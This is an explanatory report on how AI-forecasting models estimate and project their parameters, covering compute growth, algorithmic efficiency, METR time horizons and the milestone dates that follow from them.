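# Analytical models in AI forecasting: how parameters are estimated, projected and tested

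## What is an analytical model of AI progress, and what are its parameters?

An analytical model of AI progress is a small set of equations that forecasters use to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability and how fast it will improve afterwards. These models use a few quantities, mainly the computing power that AI companies buy, the efficiency of their algorithms, and how much AI itself contributes to AI research. Much of this work comes from small organisations: the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts; Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends; and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which makes grants.

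*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) contains a very small analytical model. It extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers at the leading AI companies, to the point where a company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI. The result depends on three parameters, and the AI Futures Project gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates of them for August 2026: a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a final uplift of 20. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI adds, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the model reaches the end point in spring 2028.

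Numbers like these are parameters. A parameter sets how one quantity in the model responds to another, as a doubling time does, or where a threshold lies. Larger models also need input series, which are values over time that the modeller supplies from outside the model, such as the leading company's computing power and research staff in each future year. The equations use the parameters and input series to project AI capability over time, and the forecaster reads off the date when it reaches a milestone. Input series can matter as much as parameters. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, assuming slower growth in computing power and staff by itself moved its forecast for superhuman coding about a year later (*AI Futures Model*, 2025).

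### What the models measure

Forecasters call computing power "compute" and count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen since a base year. If a developer can match last year's model with a quarter of last year's compute, software efficiency has risen fourfold. If training software became ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, and a company also used ten times the physical compute, its effective compute would rise a hundredfold. Growth in software efficiency is called algorithmic progress.

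To judge whether two AI systems have the same capability, forecasters mostly use one of two measures. The first is the time horizon, used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used 15 minutes as the 80% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model of early 2025, meaning that the model succeeded on about 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Anthropic has an internal version, AECI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points and its growth at 15 points a year, so an AI model scoring 146 was about a year behind. The project's forecasting model assumes that every tenfold increase in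 effective compute adds the same number of points.

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools speed up a person's work. At an uplift of 2, an engineer finishes a day's work in half a day. Overall AI progress speeds up by less, because researchers also wait on experiments that need compute, and part of all progress comes from using more compute. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, as Jurkovic assumed for 2024, overall progress speeds up by 7 or 8%. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7-fold. This caused alarm because a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is a much larger effect than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity.

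The outputs are mostly dates for milestones, which are defined more strictly than their names suggest. For example, an Automated Coder (AC) is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding. In the December 2025 model, an AI qualifies if, using 5% of the company's compute, it keeps the work going as fast as the human coders would without AI.

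Besides coding, research requires choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, a skill that forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has both skills. It is, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Given a month's compute, it would pick experiments as well as the company's top scientist does and then program them itself. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, including AI research. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could take over 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to AI far beyond human ability.

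Forecasts from April 2025 used an older milestone, the superhuman coder. To meet it, a company had to be able to use 5% of its compute to run thirty times as many copies of an AI as it had engineers, with each copy working thirty times as fast as its best engineer. This is harder to meet than AC, so dates for the two milestones are not directly comparable.

### Trend, model, scenario and judgement

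A trend line extends past data into the future. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and anyone can extend that line to whatever task length seems sufficient. But the line does not include the causes of its slope, so the projection stays the same even if chips and investment run short, which would slow the real trend, or AI takes over more of AI research, which would speed it up.

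A structural model includes those causes, and Davidson's report shows how much they can change a forecast. Davidson guessed that AI able to automate all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to automate a fifth of them. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, a simple calculation puts the two eight years apart. Modelling human investment more carefully and adding bottlenecks lengthened the gap to about twelve years. Davidson then let AI automate part of the research and of the wider economy, which shortened the gap to about five years. Davidson kept the 10,000-fold guess fixed throughout and changed only the list of causes. The drawback of a structural model is that each new cause adds parameters that somebody has to estimate.

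A scenario is a story about one path. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company named OpenBrain from 2025 to two alternative endings. The team, who call the scenario "one of many possible futures", wrote it period by period, then scrapped the draft and did it again. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they tried to make the big points, such as timing and government involvement, match what they thought most likely. They then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals. A story with that many details will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, even if the model behind it is sound.

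Forecasters call their final judgement their all-things-considered view, and it can differ from the model's output. In January 2026 Lifland expected AC about a year and a half later than the model's output with Lifland's own parameters, mainly to hedge against mistakes in the model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that Lifland's median for TED-AI was instead a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model omits the automation of hardware research and of the broader economy. Forecasters can also agree about a trend but disagree about what it implies. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland is how closely they think benchmarks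 track progress towards human-level AI, rather than how fast they expect scores to rise.

### Why 2027 was the likeliest year and not the median

A forecaster who is unsure when an event will happen spreads probability over many dates. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability.

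In forecasts of AI milestones, the mode tends to fall before the median, because a milestone cannot arrive in the past but might take many decades. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2029. Although 2027 is the most likely year, the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive then.

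When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, its team considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project began, but it moved to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and, as Scott Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested that readers take the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

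Many people took the title as the forecast anyway. When the new model came out, the Guardian and the Independent compared the old mode with the arrival date from a single run of the new model, with every parameter at its median. This made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was. The date from such a run can differ a good deal from the median of a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the modeller runs the model many times with parameters drawn at random from their assumed ranges.

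Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecasts for the superhuman coder have wide intervals. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also took part.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon model: median (80% interval) | Benchmarks-and-gaps model: median (80% interval) | Overall judgement: median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
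| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Every forecaster's overall judgement is later than the models' medians. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch added a year mainly because governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, and those companies might not prioritise superhuman coding. The medians have changed a lot since then. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that by November 2026 all its authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

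### From biological anchors to the AI Futures Model

The first model in this line, Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, counted algorithmic progress as extra compute, and arrived at a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required but allowed larger spending and let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median year for general AI from 2053 to 2043. Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), ties automation by AI to investment, consumption and growth across the whole economy, and includes the cost of expanding production capacity quickly. The two models behind *AI 2027*, from April 2025, dropped the brain comparison. One extended METR's time-horizon trend. The other forecast when AI would max out RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and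 then added the time needed to close the remaining gaps to real work. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model (AIFM) combined progress up to AC and the takeoff after it in one set of equations, with research taste as a separate skill. Since August 2026, its builders have also anchored it to coding uplift and AI companies' revenue.

### Why build a model instead of asking experts?

Experts disagree about timelines, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The dates are 69 years apart, although the two events are nearly the same. People at Anthropic and OpenAI were giving dates of 2027 and 2028.

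A model lets forecasters trace a disagreement to a specific assumption and test how much it affects the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same time-horizon model and the same doubling time, but Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Both medians were still 2027, but Lifland's interval ended in 2039 and Jurkovic's in 2033. The shape of the growth curve can matter much more, which makes it the better of the two questions to research. Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings assumed superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Switching to exponential growth, with everything else unchanged, delayed AC by five years, to 2034.

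Writing the assumptions down also exposes the bad ones. The time-horizon model of April 2025 implied that software progress never gets harder to achieve. Its builders had not noticed this, and they corrected it in the AIFM. Modelling changes, including this one, shifted their views more than eight months of new evidence did. This is a good argument for explicit models, but it also shows that the evidence constrained the models only loosely.

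The parameters of AI forecasting models are less well established than those of climate models, to which a reader who commented on Cotra's announcement compared the report. The reader contrasted this approach with extrapolating past temperatures or polling people with vaguely related credentials. Cotra warned that many of the inputs were not well pinned down, and the AI Futures Project describes the AIFM's parameter values as partly empirical and otherwise "intuitive guesses". In Lifland's version of the time-horizon model, the starting point of 15 minutes is measured, but the required horizon of ten years is a judgement, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

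Forecasters have to use judgement to set parameters even where data exist. Kokotajlo put present-day coding uplift at 2, which is between the 1.04 to 1.2 found in a METR study, a range METR thought too low, and the average of 4 from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing beliefs. They tried to set the August 2026 parameters without looking at the resulting dates, although Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he chose values for uplift.

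## How fast are computing power and algorithms improving, and how is that growth projected?

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so forecasters need a growth rate for each. Analysts can estimate how many chips AI companies have bought, but nobody can count improvements in algorithms the same way.

### Growth in training compute

Researchers usually approximate the compute used to train a language model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as six times the number of weights (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company keeps those figures secret, researchers estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

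Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance every year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate.

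Other measures of compute grow more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over three years, growth of 5x a year multiplies compute by 125, while growth of 2.5x a year multiplies it by about 16. So a forecaster has to decide which kind of compute the model needs. The size of the largest training run affects how capable the newest AI is, while a company's total compute limits how many experiments its researchers can run.

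Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model, published in February 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, uses a single compute series for both purposes. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, close to the growth in chip sales and well below the growth in training runs. From 2030, the yearly growth factor falls linearly from 2 to 1.25 in 2058. Research staff double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year. Kwa checked the near-term compute figure against Epoch AI's estimates and made the later slowdown roughly match the AI Futures Model.

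The assumed slowdown reduces compute growth between 2030 and 2035 from 119-fold, at 2.6x a year, to about 28-fold, and staff growth from 32-fold to 1.6-fold. Kwa draws most of the model's parameters from ranges but gives each of these series one fixed path, so the resulting spread of dates doesn't reflect uncertainty about chip supply or hiring.

### What could bend the line

The leading AI companies have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only by taking a larger share of the total. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a company had 10% of the world's AI compute and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would need all of the world's compute in less than five years. Its growth would have to slow towards the rate of chip production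 growth well before then, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out.

The length of training runs has also been growing, by about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and projects that frontier developers will reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped lengthening runs and changed nothing else, growth in training compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year. They could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but that requires larger data centres and more electricity.

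The largest data centres draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that one of that size takes about two years to build. The next two years are therefore easier to project than later ones, because companies have to start building now the data centres they want to use in 2028. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

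Growth in compute also depends on funding. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. If the total computing power of chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, spending has to grow by about 68% a year, from $1 trillion to $4.7 trillion in three years. Companies are borrowing part of the money, and in November 2026 the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was adding to risks in the financial system, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. If lenders pulled back, growth in compute could drop within a year or two, whereas Kwa's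 series, like most, has only a gentle decline.

Forecasters can also overestimate growth by reading too much into one big purchase. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, released in spring 2026, was ahead of the previous trend on some measures. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), notes that it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company that makes such a jump gets future capability early, but cannot repeat it every few months. Todd also notes that chip rental prices, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months of 2026. Demand for compute was evidently growing faster than supply.

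### Two ways to estimate software efficiency

The simpler way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a score and record how much compute successive models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. They thought this might greatly understate progress, because it leaves out the work that first made a capability possible.

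The same method can give very large estimates for language models. For each of many capability levels, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level. The weighted average was a 60-fold gain a year. This figure measures catch-up progress. A developer who wants to match an existing model can train on that model's outputs, known as distillation, while a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy. The lines also rest on few data points. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Anson Ho, mentions one line that implied a 30,000-fold gain a year.

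The other way is to fit a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and training data, and add terms that improve with time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used this one:

L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−at) + (B / D^β) · e^(−bt)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, t is the number of years since a base year, and E is the loss that no model can get below. The middle term shrinks as models grow, and the last term shrinks as datasets grow. The exponential factors represent algorithmic progress, making both terms shrink a little more each year even if N and D stay the same. After fitting the equation to hundreds of past models, the researchers can calculate how much less a later developer needs to reach the same loss. The data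 requirement, for example, falls by a factor of e^(b/β) each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year, and that the gains compounded to 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

### Why the data hardly separate compute from algorithms

Compute and algorithms improved together, so the record of frontier models is consistent with very different estimates of how much each contributed. The ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout (0.7 of a tenfold step) and each tenfold step in effective compute is worth 10 points, the rise requires 1.4 steps a year. Compute provides 0.7 of them and software the other 0.7, so software efficiency also grows fivefold a year. With the same compute growth but only 5 points per tenfold step, software has to provide 2.1 steps, or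 about 125-fold a year. At 20 points per step, compute accounts for the whole rise and software did not improve. All three versions fit the frontier's history equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind will not solve it.

Companies also choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the 2024 method's estimates of algorithmic progress in either direction. If companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, the method attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data, and its estimate is too low. If good algorithms let a company use less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and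 algorithm quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

Whitfill has some evidence that the 2024 estimate was too high. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent on data, but the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is b divided by β, so it could be nine times too high. That rate is an exponent, so if the error applied to the whole estimate, the estimate would fall from 2.8x a year to about 1.1x. Whitfill calls this a first pass and accepts that the two values may differ for other reasons. The 2024 paper attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset.

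A partial solution is to compare models that differ in compute but not in algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, using the method behind the ECI. They then compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe, so only compute explains the differences in their scores. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. Frontier models gained 0.297 points a year that compute did not explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a software gain of about 6x a year.

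The 0.168 figure is based on twelve models. Taken alone, the Llama 2 family implies a software gain of 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 family implies 20x. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because extra compute seems to have raised capability less in that family, so more of the improvement is attributed to software. With statistical error included, the range is 1x (no progress) to 50x. This fit improves on the earlier ones mainly by showing where the uncertainty comes from.

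### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments avoid the identification problem because researchers can change the algorithm and keep everything else the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed well-known improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most gave a gain of less than 2x. The individual gains over an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, multiplied to 21.7x, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9x. Even with estimates from other papers added, the improvements could account for a total gain of less than 100x at small scale, far below the 22,000x figure.

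Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. When the team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at an easy target to 29x at a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute of 2023 gives a 352x gain from the switch to early Transformers. Companies also learned in 2022 that they had been making models too large for the amount of data, and correcting this gives another 3.7x. Everything else contributes 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the 2024 estimate. Gundlach and colleagues found that new algorithms change the scaling exponents. The 2024 paper had considered this effect but left it out because it looked negligible in the historical data.

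The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency depends on the baseline used to measure it. One example is a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x. Nothing new is invented in this example after the first year, so the apparent progress comes entirely from buying more compute.

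The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI objects in its review that the team extrapolated the results to at least four orders of magnitude more compute than it had tested. The experiments also left out changes in training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested those directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, again at small scale. Using both reduced it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57x a year, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two savings would give. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text, and that the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible.

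Estimates of software progress differ partly because researchers compare different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* makes the narrowest comparison, holding both data and model size fixed.

| Source | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute for one image-recognition score, 2012 to 2019 | about 1.7x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss of past language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8x |
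| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores, using families with one recipe | 6x (1x to 50x) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 compute | 2.1x |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and datasets together, at small scale | 1.57x |
| Gundlach | Algorithms only, with data and model size fixed | 1.6x |
| MIRI | Least compute used to reach each capability level | 60x |

Ho's best guess in the 2026 review is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. This is higher than most estimates in the table because it includes post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. Companies publish very little compute data for those stages. Ho adds that the guess might change from day to day.

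### What the difference does to a forecast

Kwa assumes a software gain of 5x a year at the start of 2026. With compute growing 2.6x a year, effective compute grows 13x a year. If the software gain were 3x, effective compute would grow 7.8x a year. Over three years, the first rate would multiply effective compute by about 2,200 and the second by about 475.

At a value near the middle of Kwa's range for how fast capability becomes automation, AI needs about a millionfold more effective compute to go from automating 50% of AI research tasks to automating 99%. That takes 5.4 years if effective compute grows 13x a year and 6.7 years if it grows 7.8x, so assuming that algorithms improve 3x a year rather than 5x adds about 16 months. The spread is much wider across Ho's 80% interval for algorithmic progress, from 8.4 years at 2x a year to 2.8 years at 50x. These calculations assume constant growth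 rates, so they leave out the later slowdown in compute growth and the speedup from AI doing more of the research.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes they are independent. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that software progress depends on scale, a shortage of chips after 2029 would slow software as well, and effective compute would fall short by more than the shortage alone would cause. Ho sees some evidence against a strict link, since capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, though better data could explain that improvement.

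### The price of a score is a different quantity

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The match with the 13x growth in effective compute is a coincidence. The price is what a user pays to run a model, and it falls when chips get cheaper, when competition cuts profit margins, and when developers distil a large model into a small one. Software efficiency in a timelines model instead refers to the compute needed to train a model.

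Distillation can make a capability cheaper to use without reducing the total compute spent on training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's capability and took about 3% of the compute to train. But BERT had to be trained first, so total training compute went up while the price of using the capability went down. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* finds that training and running efficiency are also confused in comparisons of three well-known estimates of roughly 3x to 4x a year. Two of the estimates are about training and the third is about running models, so their similarity doesn't confirm them as it seems to. Kwa's model assumes that both kinds of efficiency improve at the same rate, which keeps it simple but makes it easy to use a price trend where a training trend is needed.

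### Perplexity and the choice of yardstick

Any estimate of software efficiency needs a measure of "the same capability", and in late 2026 the two leading American AI companies disagreed about one such measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and use it to set shared safety limits. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki regards better prediction as the source of the intelligence that other training methods harness. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that perplexity has also lasted while many benchmarks have become too easy.

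Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it alone as a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports Kaplan's examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

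Kaplan also expects companies to get around such a limit by making a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) gives an extreme example of the first method, in which a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity however capable it is.

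The choice between loss and benchmarks also affects forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, followed by rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. A forecaster who used loss would have found almost no progress at OpenAI in that period, even though reasoning models were quickly raising benchmark scores. This may explain part of the gap between the 2024 estimate of 2.8x, which used loss, and the 2025 estimate of 6x, which used benchmarks.

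Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models to measure how much of their progress is not reflected in lower perplexity. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. These figures suggest that if perplexity stopped improving, progress would continue at about half its recent rate (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that this estimate applies directly to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit on perplexity meant they could improve only through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

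## How does a capability trend become a date?

To turn growth in effective compute into a date, a forecaster must decide how much capability the milestone requires. The simplest method is to extrapolate a measured series of past results along a chosen curve until it crosses a threshold that stands for the milestone. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons in this way to forecast the Automated Coder (AC), and a small change in the assumed curve could move the date by two decades.

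### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if METR has none. AI models then attempt the same task several times each, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

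To each model's results, METR (2026) fits this curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h · (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is close to this case, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

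The horizon measures how hard a task is. When AI models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks can differ widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

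In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The change lowered the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the recent trend steeper.

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
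| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days (with old results for the earliest models) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth of 3.6x a year, while 89 days means 17x. The forecaster therefore has to decide which years represent the trend, and a short window contains few models. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Partly because of the new version, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

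In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings. Models would get there in mid-2028 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or in late 2029 at the long-run rate of 196 days per doubling.

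### What happens where long tasks run out

To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 it had few of these left. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

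With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on details of the analysis. In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only added successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the odd failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve fell more steeply, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon. In another check, METR left out the publicly available tasks. The 50% horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of AI research tasks at which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks.

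The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR calculated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Many tasks that seem extremely long are probably shorter in reality. METR's rough correction for this lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

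These errors matter less for the slope. If METR overstates every task's length by the same factor, every model's horizon rises by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by about five months.

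An error that grows with task length would change the slope. The data are weakest on whether such an error exists, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1. ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short.

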